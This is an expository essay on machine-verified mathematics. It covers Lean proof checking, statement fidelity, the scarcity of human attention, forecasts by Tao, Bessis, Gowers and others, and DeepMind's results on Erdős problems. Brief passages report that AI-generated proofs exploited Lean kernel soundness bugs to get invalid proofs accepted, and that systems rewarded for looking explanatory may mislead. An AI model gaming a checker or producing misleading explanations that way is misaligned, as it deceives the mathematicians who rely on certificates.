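# Machine-verified results and the scarcity of human attention in mathematics

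## What a proof checker certifies and what it leaves to readers

Machine-verified mathematics is the body of theorems whose proofs a computer program has checked step by step. People have written such proofs by hand since the late 1960s, slowly and in code that few mathematicians could read. Language models now produce candidate proofs "in amounts that no one could write out by hand" (Coretto, 2026, *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*), and the checking program rejects those that fail. The number of mathematicians has not grown comparably. This raises the question of what a human reader still has to do with a theorem once one machine has found it and another has checked it.

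### Theorem, proof and kernel

A theorem is a statement that somebody has proved, and a proof is an argument that leads to it from axioms or from earlier theorems. In journals the argument is prose. It skips steps that a trained reader can supply, and referees judge whether the gaps are harmless. A formal proof skips nothing: its author writes both statement and argument in an artificial language, and every step has to follow from previous ones by a fixed rule. A proof assistant is the software in which people write such proofs and which checks them. Mathematicians mostly use one called Lean, originally the work of Leonardo de Moura at Microsoft Research. A complete theorem in Lean can be very short:

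```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
```

The name comes first, the statement is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof follows. Here the proof is a single command, `rfl` (for "reflexivity"), which works because both sides compute to the same number. Changing the 2 to a 3 makes Lean report an error. Lean also requires distinctions that most people never have reason to notice. For natural numbers, n + 0 = n holds by the definition of addition, but 0 + n = n needs a proof by induction.

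Lean is a large program, but trust in it rests on a small part, the kernel. Commands like `rfl`, known as tactics, assemble a full derivation, and the kernel then checks each inference in it. Tactics may contain bugs, but *Formalizing Flag Algebras in Lean* (2026), which deals with a technique from combinatorics, explains that a faulty tactic or a wrong input makes the check fail and cannot produce a false theorem. From here on, "certified result" means a formal statement whose proof the kernel has accepted.

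In Coretto's account, the kernel certifies only that a theorem's conclusion follows from its stated hypotheses, given the library and the standard axioms. His example is the dominated convergence theorem, which lets an analyst exchange a limit and an integral. A statistics paper invokes it in a phrase, but a Lean user has to supply proofs that the functions are measurable, that some integrable function dominates them, that the bound holds almost everywhere, and that the functions converge almost everywhere. A user who cannot prove one of these four conditions may add it to the hypotheses of the new theorem instead. The kernel accepts that too, since it checks the derivation and not whether the theorem assumes too much.

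Formal proofs in Lean don't have to start from the axioms, because they can cite results already in Mathlib, the main shared library of formal mathematics for Lean, which a community writes and reviews. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, from 770 contributors. That is still a fraction of mathematics. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) complained that he could not yet even state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, let alone prove them. He placed his hope in autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. In September 2025, a software agent called Gauss formalized a classical version of the prime number theorem, with a mathematician breaking the argument into steps for it.

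### Validity, fidelity, significance

A proof is valid if each step follows from the previous ones. The proof checker's kernel verifies this by computer, so checking twice as many proofs takes twice as much computing but no more human reading. Kontorovich illustrates the value of this with a thought experiment. He would not rely on a system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct, because he would have to read all 100 to find the incorrect one. But he would enthusiastically use a system that produced ten papers a year, each with a certified proof and a formal statement that he could read for himself.

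The guarantee extends to proofs from untrusted sources. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs like malicious ones and prescribes the same procedure for both. The reader writes the statement in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves the statement in the file. The reader must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel's implementation of it, comparator and its sandbox, and the person who wrote the statement.

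That last item is fidelity, whether a formal statement and its definitions match the informal question. Mundane details can cause a mismatch. In Lean every function has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib sets 1/0 equal to 0. The Archimedean property says that for every real ε > 0 there is a natural number N with 1/N < ε. Kontorovich writes this in Lean in the obvious way and proves it at once by choosing N = 0. The proof is valid, but the theorem is useless because its author forgot to require that N be positive. The Riemann zeta function, similarly, has no value at 1, but Lean requires one. If the construction had happened to give 0 there, the usual wording of the Riemann hypothesis would have been false in Lean for reasons unrelated to prime numbers. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who formalized the function for Mathlib, worked out that the value is not 0.

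Experts check fidelity by reading the formal statement and its definitions, a task called a statement audit below. This takes far less work than reading the proof. For Carleson's theorem, a deep result about Fourier series, the audit covers 170 lines on top of Mathlib, and the whole project is more than a hundred times as long, according to *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026). But people have to do an audit for every result. Ten thousand audits of that size would cover 1.7 million lines, close to the roughly 2 million that Kontorovich gave for all of Mathlib in 2025. Mismatches are also too common to skip the audits. Coretto cites three independent projects that found formal statements that differed from the intended claims. He also reports that critics disputed OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that an internal system had solved a form of the Navier–Stokes problem, arguing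 that the theorem certified in Lean establishes less than the accompanying paper claims.

Machines can help catch mistranslations that are false. AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, searches for a proof of a statement and a proof of its negation at the same time. It refuted many statements that Kontorovich had drafted, each time because he had left out an assumption. The Archimedean slip produced a true statement, so this method misses it, and no program can compare a formal statement with an intention that nobody has written down formally.

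Christian Szegedy, who led the team behind Gauss, thinks this worry is misplaced. He told Kontorovich that mathematics corrects itself, because people who use a wrong statement will find the fault, and a wrong statement that nobody uses does no harm. Kontorovich was impressed but did not adopt this view. History supports the argument, since mathematicians have often misstated things at first and repaired them later. But the argument assumes there are enough users. Correction through use is itself a form of reading, and if results multiply faster than users, more errors will go uncorrected. Those errors are harmless only as long as nobody trusts a headline result without checking what was proved.

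No proof checker certifies a result's significance, meaning whether it is new, whether others can use it, and whether it explains anything. Mathematicians judge this by reading, and the work grows at least in proportion to the number of results, probably faster, because judging whether a result is new requires comparing it with everything else that has appeared. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), on Lean in system identification, takes the optimistic view that the effort saved on line-by-line checking can go to judging significance. This is fair for authors who chose their own theorems, but for a field facing machine output it depends on how much output there is. Suppose referees can keep up with the current supply of papers and spend nine-tenths of their time on checking. If a proof checker takes over that part, they can handle ten times as many papers, but if the supply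 grows a hundredfold, nine in ten will go unread.

### True statements without end

There is no natural limit to the pile. Let T be any theorem with a certified proof. For each number n a program can write down the statement "T and n = n" and prove it by joining the proof of T to `rfl`. For n = 7 the result looks like this:

```
theorem T_and_7 : T ∧ 7 = 7 := ⟨proof_of_T, rfl⟩
```

A loop of a few lines can generate such statements for as long as the computer runs. They are all different and valid, and each says exactly what it appears to say, but none is worth reading.

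A mechanical filter that discarded every statement logically equivalent to T would remove such padding, but it would also remove every other theorem. Any two provable statements are provably equivalent, because each can be proved without assuming the other. A usable filter needs a finer measure, such as how much work it takes to get from one theorem to another, and people can disagree about how little work makes a result trivial. The padding above is easy to recognize, but when a machine obtains a lemma by combining six known facts in a way nobody happened to need, somebody may have to read the lemma to find out whether it is padding.

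### Correctness and the value of a proof

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) make a more general version of this point in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. They argue that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. They call a proof correct if it can be translated into some formal system, and say it has epistemic value if it is well suited to do what proofs do in mathematical practice. They are arguing against what philosophers call the Standard View, which holds that an ordinary proof is good because it corresponds to a formal one.

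They give two reasons why correctness is not enough. The proposition may be of no interest, either because nobody learns anything from it or because it concerns structures unconnected to the rest of mathematics. The proof may also fail to convey why the proposition is true. One could object that interest is subjective, so any correct proof might have value for someone. They answer that they mean value for the goals mathematicians actually have, and that producing sentences a formal system allows is not one of those goals.

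The main argument that mathematics need not be correct to be valuable is that some mistakes have led to important work. Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* of 1895 founded algebraic topology, but it had so many errors that he wrote five supplements. One of his false claims, about spaces that resemble the three-dimensional sphere, led him to the Poincaré conjecture, and work on that conjecture has since earned four Fields Medals. Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive mathematics from logic failed when Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it, and that failure was a major motivation for axiomatic set theory.

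The strongest and most obvious objection is that "proof" is a word for success. A failed proof is not a proof, so it cannot do a proof's job of justifying belief. Poincaré's errors would then show that a wrong paper can be great, without undermining the Standard View. Weatherall and Wolfson reply that justification comes from a whole process of hunting for counterexamples, trying techniques and drawing connections, and that failed attempts contribute to this process too. But they concede that an incorrect proof justifies nothing by itself and that satisfactory justification eventually needs a correct argument. They also offer no example of an accepted proof that resists formalization, and doubt that anyone could. These concessions make their claim about necessity milder than it first sounds. Their claim about sufficiency does not depend on the one about necessity, and they note that many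 defenders of the Standard View agree with them about sufficiency.

Whether an unread proof can be worth anything is a harder question. Weatherall and Wolfson hold that a machine's proof counts only to the extent that it prompts human mathematicians to think. Kontorovich looks forward to people building on certified theorems without reading the proofs, as engineers build with standard parts. These views are closer than they seem, because Weatherall and Wolfson accept that merely knowing a theorem is true can be valuable when other proofs rely on it. For that purpose, a faithful statement and a certificate are enough, provided somebody wants the statement. Nobody wants "T and 7 = 7", for example, because anyone who could use it already has T.

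### Attention as the scarce good

The economist Herbert Simon described the general problem in a talk published in 1971. *Economics of Information Overload* (Conversable Economist, 2015) reproduces parts of it. Simon's neighbours had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit, and he observed that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Information similarly uses up the attention of its recipients, who bear most of its burden, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) retells his cautionary tale about a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind whenever there was a lot of world news. The office bought much faster printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the minister and others who had to read the dispatches could cope with more of them.

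Simon also held that a system reduces the demand on other people's attention only if it absorbs more information than it puts out. The kernel meets this condition because it takes in thousands of lines and returns a yes or a no. A program that emits theorems nobody asked for does not, however good its proofs are. Simon's systems can save attention by storing information so that others need not receive it, or, as *Information and Attention* quotes him, by transforming or filtering it into something that takes fewer hours to absorb. In mathematics, the transforming is digestion, which means shortening and explaining a proof and connecting it to earlier mathematics until people can use it. The filtering is triage, which means sorting results by how much they deserve a reader's time before anyone reads them in full. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, speaking on the same panel, wanted some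 redundancy among filters so that a single bottleneck could not eliminate something that mattered.

Mathematics is a good place to study this because a proof checker can separate the question of whether a result is true from the question of whether it is worth reading. Readers of machine-written medical reviews have to judge both at once, and a refusal to read could come from either doubt. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and prominent advocate of Lean, told Kontorovich that he feels much less inclined to read machine-written papers properly because they come from systems aimed at plausibility rather than truth. A certificate removes that reason, at least in the areas where Mathlib is rich enough to state the theorem. If mathematicians still don't read certified results, the reason cannot be distrust of the proofs.

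## Forecasts of more proofs than readers, from the 1970s to 2026

### Ulam's dilemma

Mathematicians worried about having too many theorems long before machines produced any. In his autobiography *Adventures of a Mathematician* (1976), Stanislaw Ulam recalls estimating in his head that journals publish about 100,000 theorems a year. Two younger mathematicians who heard the figure went to a library, multiplied the number of journals by the issues per year, the papers per issue and the theorems per paper, and got nearly 200,000.

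Philip Davis and Reuben Hersh named the consequence Ulam's dilemma in *The Mathematical Experience* (1981). Nobody can survey 200,000 theorems a year, and good theorems stand out only in comparison with the rest, so nobody can judge which ones matter. Davis and Hersh take the truth of the theorems for granted and address only their significance.

Arguably, nobody has to survey everything, because specialists follow their own field and textbooks carry the best of it to everyone else. This worked partly because people wrote the theorems. If 50,000 mathematicians had written Ulam's 200,000 theorems a year, each would have written four on average, and every theorem would have had at least one advocate who understood it, whereas a machine's theorem may have none.

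Specialists also miss relevant work outside their field. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the former research mathematician David Bessis recalls inventing a structure that let him settle a well-known conjecture, then discovering that it was essentially equivalent to a construction from algebraic K-theory, a different branch of mathematics. He estimates that a mathematician reads a few hundred articles in a career, less than 0.1 percent of the literature. He calls the stock of unnoticed connections the Overhang and expects it to be gigantic.

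Language models may be the first readers able to search the mathematical literature. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research questions meant to test AI systems. Two of the ten already had solutions in the literature, and most of the models used them. Each such find supports Ulam's claim that much mathematics goes unseen. Finding these results with models makes retrieval less of a problem, but it doesn't help anyone judge which results are important.

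### Proofs that nobody reads

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* against the movement to prove by formal methods that software does what it should. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) restates their thesis that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after people have read it, criticized it, generalized it and absorbed it into their own work. All of this takes attention, which is strictly limited, so mathematicians will not come to believe a theorem from thousands of lines of mechanical derivation that nobody will read. Unlike Ulam's dilemma, which treats validity as settled, this argument makes even belief in a theorem depend on readers.

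The Kepler conjecture is a hard case for the view that mathematicians validate proofs through a social process. It concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, and Thomas Hales's proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees at *Annals of Mathematics* worked on the proof for years and could not certify all of it. Hales therefore set out to have a computer check it, which took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines of proof scripts. The computer check confirmed the proof after the social process had ended without a verdict.

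Still, many people knew Hales's strategy by then, and a human team wrote the formal version, so the case doesn't show that mathematicians can come to believe a proof no one has read. A better test would be a certified result whose proof no person has followed. If mathematicians cite it without a proviso and build on it, the 1979 thesis is wrong about belief, but if they keep writing "assuming the machine proof is right", the thesis has held up.

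### Rav's oracle and Joyal's referee

In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), the philosopher of mathematics Yehuda Rav imagined Pythiagora, a desktop oracle that gives an instant and correct verdict on any proposition. Its owners would never need to prove anything and would only have to decide what was worth asking. Rav thought they would soon run out of questions, because mathematicians get their ideas and conjectures from working on proofs. He held that mathematical knowledge is in the proofs, which theorems summarize much as headlines summarize news.

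Lehalle (2026) argues in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* that Pythiagora now exists in systems that join a language model to a proof checker. This overstates the resemblance, because present systems leave many questions open and, when they succeed, return both a verdict and a proof that people can search for ideas. Rav's fear would be borne out if the problems that machines settle stopped leading to new conjectures. A steady flow of conjectures drawn from machine proofs would count against it.

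Lehalle also draws an analogy with economics. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that if market prices already reflected all information, nobody would have a reason to pay to gather it. Similarly, Lehalle argues, if proofs took no effort, the incentive to prove would disappear unless people selected which problems to pose. The analogy explains why the reward moves from proving to posing, but it does not establish his further claim that a machine cannot find important problems by itself. He reasons that a formal system has in effect already answered any question it can reach. But an oracle that could answer every question would still have to pick one, and his argument does not rule out a program that picks well.

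In 2018 the category theorist André Joyal made a more cheerful forecast. He expected authors to submit papers together with a machine verification, so that referees would no longer check proofs and would only have to decide whether a result is interesting. He thought this a better job and expected publication to speed up. Lehalle, who quotes him, objects that much refereeing was never about correctness. The main dispute over one of Lehalle's own papers was whether to split it into theory and application, and over another it was whether to write the argument in the language of probability or of partial differential equations. If this is typical, machine verification saves referees less time than Joyal supposed.

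Events since then seem to count against Joyal's forecast but do not quite test it. Lehalle reports that automated submissions have overwhelmed journals and that several, including *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics*, have stopped evaluating new manuscripts. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician in Bengaluru, told The Indian Express that "the journal economy will collapse" if a model as good as a Fields medallist becomes available for $100 a month. Joyal, however, was imagining a journal in which every submission has a certificate, and his forecast would be wrong if such a journal took as long as before to reach decisions.

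### A golden age and a library

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, divided the forecast into two stages in his 2000 essay *Rough Structure and Classification*. Computers would first take over the routine parts of research, and mathematicians would enjoy a golden age. It would be short, because the same progress would lead to machines that prove theorems well, leaving people to operate them. This assumes that the machines' proofs are correct. The first stage has clearly begun. The second would be complete when adding a human expert no longer improves a machine's chance of finding a proof. The forecast would be wrong if experts continued to improve that chance for decades.

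Gowers's picture of 2026 is an archive of nearly forgotten results. Mathematicians have long forgotten results, and De Millo, Lipton and Perlis already observed that most published theorems are ignored. A machine-made archive differs because it could hold theorems that no person ever knew, so no author would remember them when they became useful. Whether this matters depends on retrieval. The archive functions as a reference library if later work, by people or machines, regularly draws on old entries, but Gowers's picture is accurate if the share of entries that anyone uses falls towards zero as the archive grows.

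Daniel Litt takes a more hopeful view in *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* (February 2026). The title refers to Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that contains every possible book, nearly all of them gibberish. Litt thinks proofs on demand would raise new questions, so mathematics would not run out. He expects that within a few years AI systems will autonomously produce work comparable to the best few papers.

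The forecast depends on reliable proofs, which were not available when Litt wrote. By his count, which Bessis reproduces, the attempts on First Proof together solved between six and eight of the ten problems. They also produced a great deal of garbage, including wrong solutions described as formalized in Lean, and OpenAI could not tell which of its own solutions were right. Only one problem had a credible formal solution, which a person had orchestrated by hand. It has since become easier to ensure that a proof is valid. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean, following a simplified version of the known proof.

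Another of Litt's observations fits less well with his optimism. Human authors who solved the First Proof problems often invented objects and terms that captured what they were doing, while the models "usually just plow ahead". New questions tend to come from new concepts. Bessis describes a usual cycle in which a mathematician settles an old problem by noticing a connection, and in doing so introduces concepts and problems that keep others busy. A solver that doesn't introduce new ones uses up questions without replacing them. One could check this by comparing how many follow-up questions specialists took up from a group of machine-solved problems and from a comparable group solved by people.

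### Cars on old roads

Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, has compared AI in mathematics to the arrival of the automobile. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he likens journals, conferences, mentoring and citations to old roads that were built for work at human speed and that faster cars clog. Humans prove results slowly, but along the way they gain expertise, explore the surrounding mathematics and record instructive dead ends. A machine that goes straight from hypothesis to result leaves this out. Tao would rather build separate roads for machines than adapt the machines to the old ones.

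Tao's view of where the bottleneck lies has shifted. In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, he said that ideas now take almost no effort to produce and that the remaining work is to verify and evaluate them. He also said that the amount of automation one can use before it turns into slop is roughly proportional to the strictness of the verification. On that view, strict checking is the remedy. In his spring 2026 Stanford keynote, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, which survives in an unofficial transcript, he said that a Lean certificate would be only a partial solution because people would still need to digest a flood of formally verified proofs. This later forecast is stronger because it already assumes that machines can establish validity, so better checking cannot refute it.

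In the keynote, Tao separates a project's explicit goal, such as proving a conjecture, from implicit goals that nobody used to state: the authors should learn something, the new technique should be recognizable, and the proof should connect to earlier work and suggest what to try next. People who reach the explicit goal usually meet many of the implicit ones along the way, but an AI system can reach it without meeting any of them. Tao therefore divides solving a problem into generation, verification and digestion, and says the first two have become much faster while the third "has not budged".

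According to The Stanford Daily, his test for the third stage is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". The test is easy to run and hard to fake, since audience questions expose a speaker who has only memorized the steps. It is also demanding, because many published human proofs would fail it once their authors had retired.

A listener at Stanford raised Szemerédi's theorem, whose first proof was complicated and opaque and whose later proofs explained much more. Tao agreed that people often digest a result after its discovery, and that knowing a theorem is true can help them find a better proof. But he worried that if there were ten or a hundred results at the level of Szemerédi's, and the same few people able to digest them, most would remain undigested.

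Tao doubts that AI systems can be trained to digest proofs for people, because a system rewarded for looking explanatory may produce explanations that mislead. He adds that some papers show their importance only years later. Patel gives an example from astronomy in his introduction to an interview with Tao, *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*. Copernicus's circular orbits predicted the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's system did, so an early score would have favoured the wrong theory. But Tao's own test suggests how he could turn out to be mistaken. Someone would learn a machine proof entirely from machine explanations, then give the talk and answer the questions. If that became routine and quick, the backlog would shrink. It would not vanish, because people have to understand the proofs for themselves, as Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said at the same conference.

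By autumn Tao was calling for a "Math 2.0". In a Caltech lecture on 9 October, announced in *AIM Public Lecture Series* (2026) as "Machine Assisted Proof", he said that "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone is now actively harmful". The Indian Express reports that he compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide mathematicians as they explore but are not the destination. Soha's *'Thần đồng toán học' Terence Tao kêu gọi chuyển sang Toán học*, a Vietnamese news report, says he made the same appeal at Harvard, where he urged mathematicians to turn to posing questions, explaining theorems and directing the machines.

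A stronger claim than that of a backlog is that an early answer can leave a field worse off than no answer, because people stop exploring around the problem. DeMillo and Lipton accept this but dispute Tao's description of the older practice, "Math 1.0", as fixated on solving problems. They point out that mathematicians have long honoured second proofs, such as the elementary proof of the prime number theorem that Erdős and Selberg gave half a century after the first. Their example shows that digesting a result can earn prestige when the theorem is famous, but Tao is worried about the many results that are not famous. One could test the claim of harm by checking whether people publish fewer new approaches to a problem once a machine has solved it.

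### The theorem economy

Bessis explains why mathematicians might not volunteer to digest proofs. In his account, they created value mostly by finding the right concepts, but their profession rewarded them for proving theorems. This worked because hard theorems required new concepts, so a proof was evidence that its author had found some. Bessis built his reputation by proving a conjecture about reflection groups, but he thinks the definitions that made the proof possible were the better work. When a machine proves theorems without forming concepts, a proof is no longer evidence of new concepts, and the profession rewards the wrong work.

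His main example is the work on sphere packing in dimensions 8 and 24 for which Maryna Viazovska won a Fields medal. A group was already formalizing it when Math, Inc., a company whose agent Gauss had also formalized the prime number theorem, finished the job in early 2026 with about 200,000 lines of Lean. The proof checked, but it offered no clean definitions or general lemmas for others to reuse, and nobody else could now get credit for being first. Patrick Massot, an expert in formalization, predicted that AI companies would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland". Tao describes the same incentive problem with an imaginary case in which a million lines of tangled code certify the classification of finite simple groups and nobody is eager to write a readable version.

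Bessis therefore forecasts two layers of formal mathematics: an intelligible one, embodied by Mathlib, and "Mathslop", a library of results with certified proofs that no human has ever understood. The forecast assumes that validity is settled, since certification is the lower layer's only merit. Bessis grants that such results may still have considerable value. He would find it rational to spend ten billion dollars of computing on the equations of plasma containment if that brought fusion power closer, even if understanding had to wait a century, but he would not say the same of the Riemann hypothesis.

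There are two good reasons to doubt parts of this. First, a mathematics professor who commented on the essay did not recognize the honour code it describes, and said the colleagues he knows care more about what a person brings to their community than about who proved what. If he is right, people may clean up machine proofs even without credit for proving something first. Second, mathslop might be temporary, because the machines that produce it could learn to rewrite it. Bessis expects artificial systems to manage this eventually but put their ability in 2026 at barely above zero. His forecast would fail if machines began turning opaque certified proofs into library code that human maintainers accept and reuse. It gains support as long as unread proofs accumulate faster than anyone rewrites them, and the one for Fermat's Last Theorem added 13 million lines.

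### DeMillo and Lipton's three objections

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. DeMillo and Lipton, two of the 1979 authors, responded by calling the release "industrial pollution" and arguing that a proof people cannot read does not function as a proof. They raise objections about specification, regress and utility. In the first two, they deny that machines have settled validity and fidelity, and in the third they grant both for the sake of argument.

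The objection from specification is that somebody has to check the definitions. Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. Euler had no definition that excluded a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which the sum is 0, or a cube with a cubical hollow inside, for which it is 4. Mathematicians needed another century of counterexamples to reach a satisfactory definition. A model that writes its own definitions may therefore correctly prove the wrong statement.

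This is right about fidelity, but the example also supports formalization. Euler's formula is false under a definition of "polyhedron" that admits the picture frame, so a sound kernel would accept no proof until the author added the missing condition, much as AlphaProof's refutations exposed the assumptions that Kontorovich had left out. DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they predict that for truly interesting theorems formal provers "will always report *FAILED*", since the Kepler conjecture, Viazovska's theorems and Fermat's Last Theorem are interesting and all have formal proofs. The milder objection would be vindicated if experts audited certified headline results and judged that a high proportion of them proved something other than the result claimed.

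Under the heading of regress, they ask who checks the checker. They say a reader must trust the language model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. The kernel and a statement audit remove the need to trust the first two, but the reader must still trust the compiler and the kernel. Ken Thompson argued in 1984 that inspecting a program cannot show that it is trustworthy if the tools that compile it are compromised, and this also applies to Lean.

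DeMillo and Lipton also report that, during what Tao called the "summer of Lean soundness bugs", the Lean kernel accepted invalid AI-generated proofs. These included a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd n by 3n + 1. An independent checker called Nanoda missed the errors too. If two checkers can miss the same errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A human author rarely stumbles on a gap in the kernel, but a program that tries millions of proofs and keeps whatever passes may well find one, and it can then prove anything from a single contradiction.

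However, a repaired kernel can recheck every old proof given enough computing time, whereas no journal can have its back issues refereed again. The "Single Point of Collapse" that DeMillo and Lipton fear, in which one false lemma brings down everything built on it, is therefore less likely to be permanent. A good measure of the danger is how many established results fail when people rerun their proofs after a repair. DeMillo and Lipton are right if large parts of a shared library fail, but the foundation was sound enough if the only proofs that fail are those that exploited the bug.

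The objection from utility is that a verified result may have little value even if the specification and the checker are perfect. A certificate shows only whether the result was verified, and DeMillo and Lipton compare its value to that of knowing the trillionth digit of π. They consider a manuscript effectively useless if a graduate student cannot learn a new way of thinking from it.

This is correct for a statement that nobody needs, but other proofs may rely on that bit, as Weatherall and Wolfson accept. Number theorists have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", including sharp bounds on the error in estimates of how many primes lie below a given number. DeMillo and Lipton remark that such conditional theorems remain valid whether or not the hypothesis holds. But anyone who wants the bound itself has to know that the hypothesis is true, and a certified proof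 would establish that, however unreadable it was. No comparable results depend on a digit of π. Tao names a more modest use in explicit number theory, where people work out the numerical constants in known bounds. Each improvement should carry through to other bounds, as in a spreadsheet, but hardly anyone wants to redo the calculations. Counting the certified theorems that later work uses without borrowing anything from their proofs would give an estimate of how often unread proofs are useful in these ways.

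DeMillo and Lipton end by challenging developers to choose one important theorem and send someone to present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, defend the definitions, and answer questions from the audience. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts for short talks, and acceptance does not certify that a result is correct. The challenge is nearly the same as Tao's test, although DeMillo and Lipton otherwise think him too accommodating. A company could pass it by paying a mathematician to spend months on a single proof. That would show that people can understand that proof if they are paid to study it, but it would be little evidence about the other 721 manuscripts unless the company paid for those as well.

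## Erdős problems: how many correct answers turned out to matter

Gowers and Bessis both forecast many correct results that hardly anyone uses. Early counts of how many correct machine answers were worth having come from the problems that Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed throughout his life. Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who worked mainly in number theory and combinatorics and wrote more than 1,500 papers.

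### Thomas Bloom's list

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects Erdős's problems on a public website, where each problem has a page with its status and a discussion thread. On 31 October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open, according to Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke's chapter in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

Bloom's site suits automated systems because most of the problems fit in a sentence or two and a program can try hundreds of them in one run. But the problems differ greatly in depth. Some are central conjectures that have occupied specialists for decades, and Erdős offered prize money for many of those. Others were obscure problems that mathematicians had forgotten until the site made them popular. Readers therefore can't judge the importance of a machine's solution without knowing which problem it solved.

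Erdős scattered his questions over many papers, and the site can list a problem as open long after someone has published a solution. Sawhney and Sellke found published solutions to ten problems that the site did not record as solved, and important partial results on ten more. They add that mathematicians have wasted a fair amount of effort on problems whose answers were already known.

In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, formalized them in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that mathematicians generally consider these among the easier Erdős problems. Problem 397 had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Problem 728 was open, but it was minor and could be solved with known methods.

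### Google DeepMind's pass through 700 open problems

A team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, on 700 problems that the site listed as open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose. A model screened them first, and human experts then graded the answers that remained.

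| Stage | Number left | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 | Bloom's site |
| Candidate answers | 212 | AI verifier |
| Answers that could be graded | 200 | Human experts |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | Human experts |
| Answers to the intended question | 13 | Human experts |
| Apparently new solutions | 5 | Human experts, after searching the literature |

Of the 200 graded answers, 137 were wrong. If the answers had been written in Lean, a proof checker would have rejected those 137 without anyone reading them. Of the 63 correct answers, 50 did not address the question Erdős meant to ask, and no proof checker can detect that.

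The answer to Problem 654 is correct but leaves the main question open. The problem is whether, among any n points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia showed that the answer is no. It put half the points on the horizontal axis, at 2^j and −2^j for a range of exponents j, and the other half on the vertical axis, at 3^k and −3^k. A circle meets each axis at most twice, so a circle through four of these points would pass through two on each axis. By a standard theorem about intersecting chords, a power of 2 would then equal a power of 3, which is impossible.

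For any point on the vertical axis, the n/2 points on the horizontal axis give only n/4 distances, because they come in mirror-image pairs whose members are equally far from it. The other points on the vertical axis give fewer than n/2 distances, so the total is below 3n/4, well short of n. The same reasoning works for points on the horizontal axis.

This counterexample settles the question as the site then worded it. But Erdős had posed the question in two earlier papers, one written with János Pach, with the further condition that no three points lie on a line, and all of Aletheia's points lie on two lines. Aletheia identified the extra condition and tried that version too, but its answer was incorrect. Feng and colleagues therefore credit it with solving only part of the problem. They remark that the counterexample's simplicity makes one wonder how carefully anyone had thought about the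 question.

Problem 75 was a more complete failure, because Erdős himself had misstated it. The problem concerns infinite graphs (networks of points joined by edges) that need uncountably many colours to keep joined points from sharing one. In a 1995 paper, Erdős left out the condition that the graph have at most ℵ₁ points, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable number. Bloom's site copied his wording accurately. Aletheia solved the printed version, and another internal model solved a stronger printed version with a graph that has more points than the intended problem allows. The team learned of the mistake only after consulting outside experts. A statement audit that compared the answer with the website, or even with the 1995 paper, would not have caught it.

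Before that, the team had spent time checking whether the stronger solution was new. They found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper by Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, which the model had not cited. They could not tell from the model's logs whether it had rediscovered the argument or absorbed it in training. They call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". A certificate does not rule it out, because it shows only that the proof is valid.

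Of the 13 answers that addressed the intended question, eight were to problems already solved in the literature. Sometimes Aletheia found the existing solution itself, as with problem 705, where its answer quoted a theorem from 2000 that immediately settles the problem. In other cases it wrote its own proof and people later found an older one. A revision in February 2026, after publication, moved problem 935 to the rediscoveries, leaving five new solutions. The team described the argument for problem 935 as being at the level of an exercise for graduate students.

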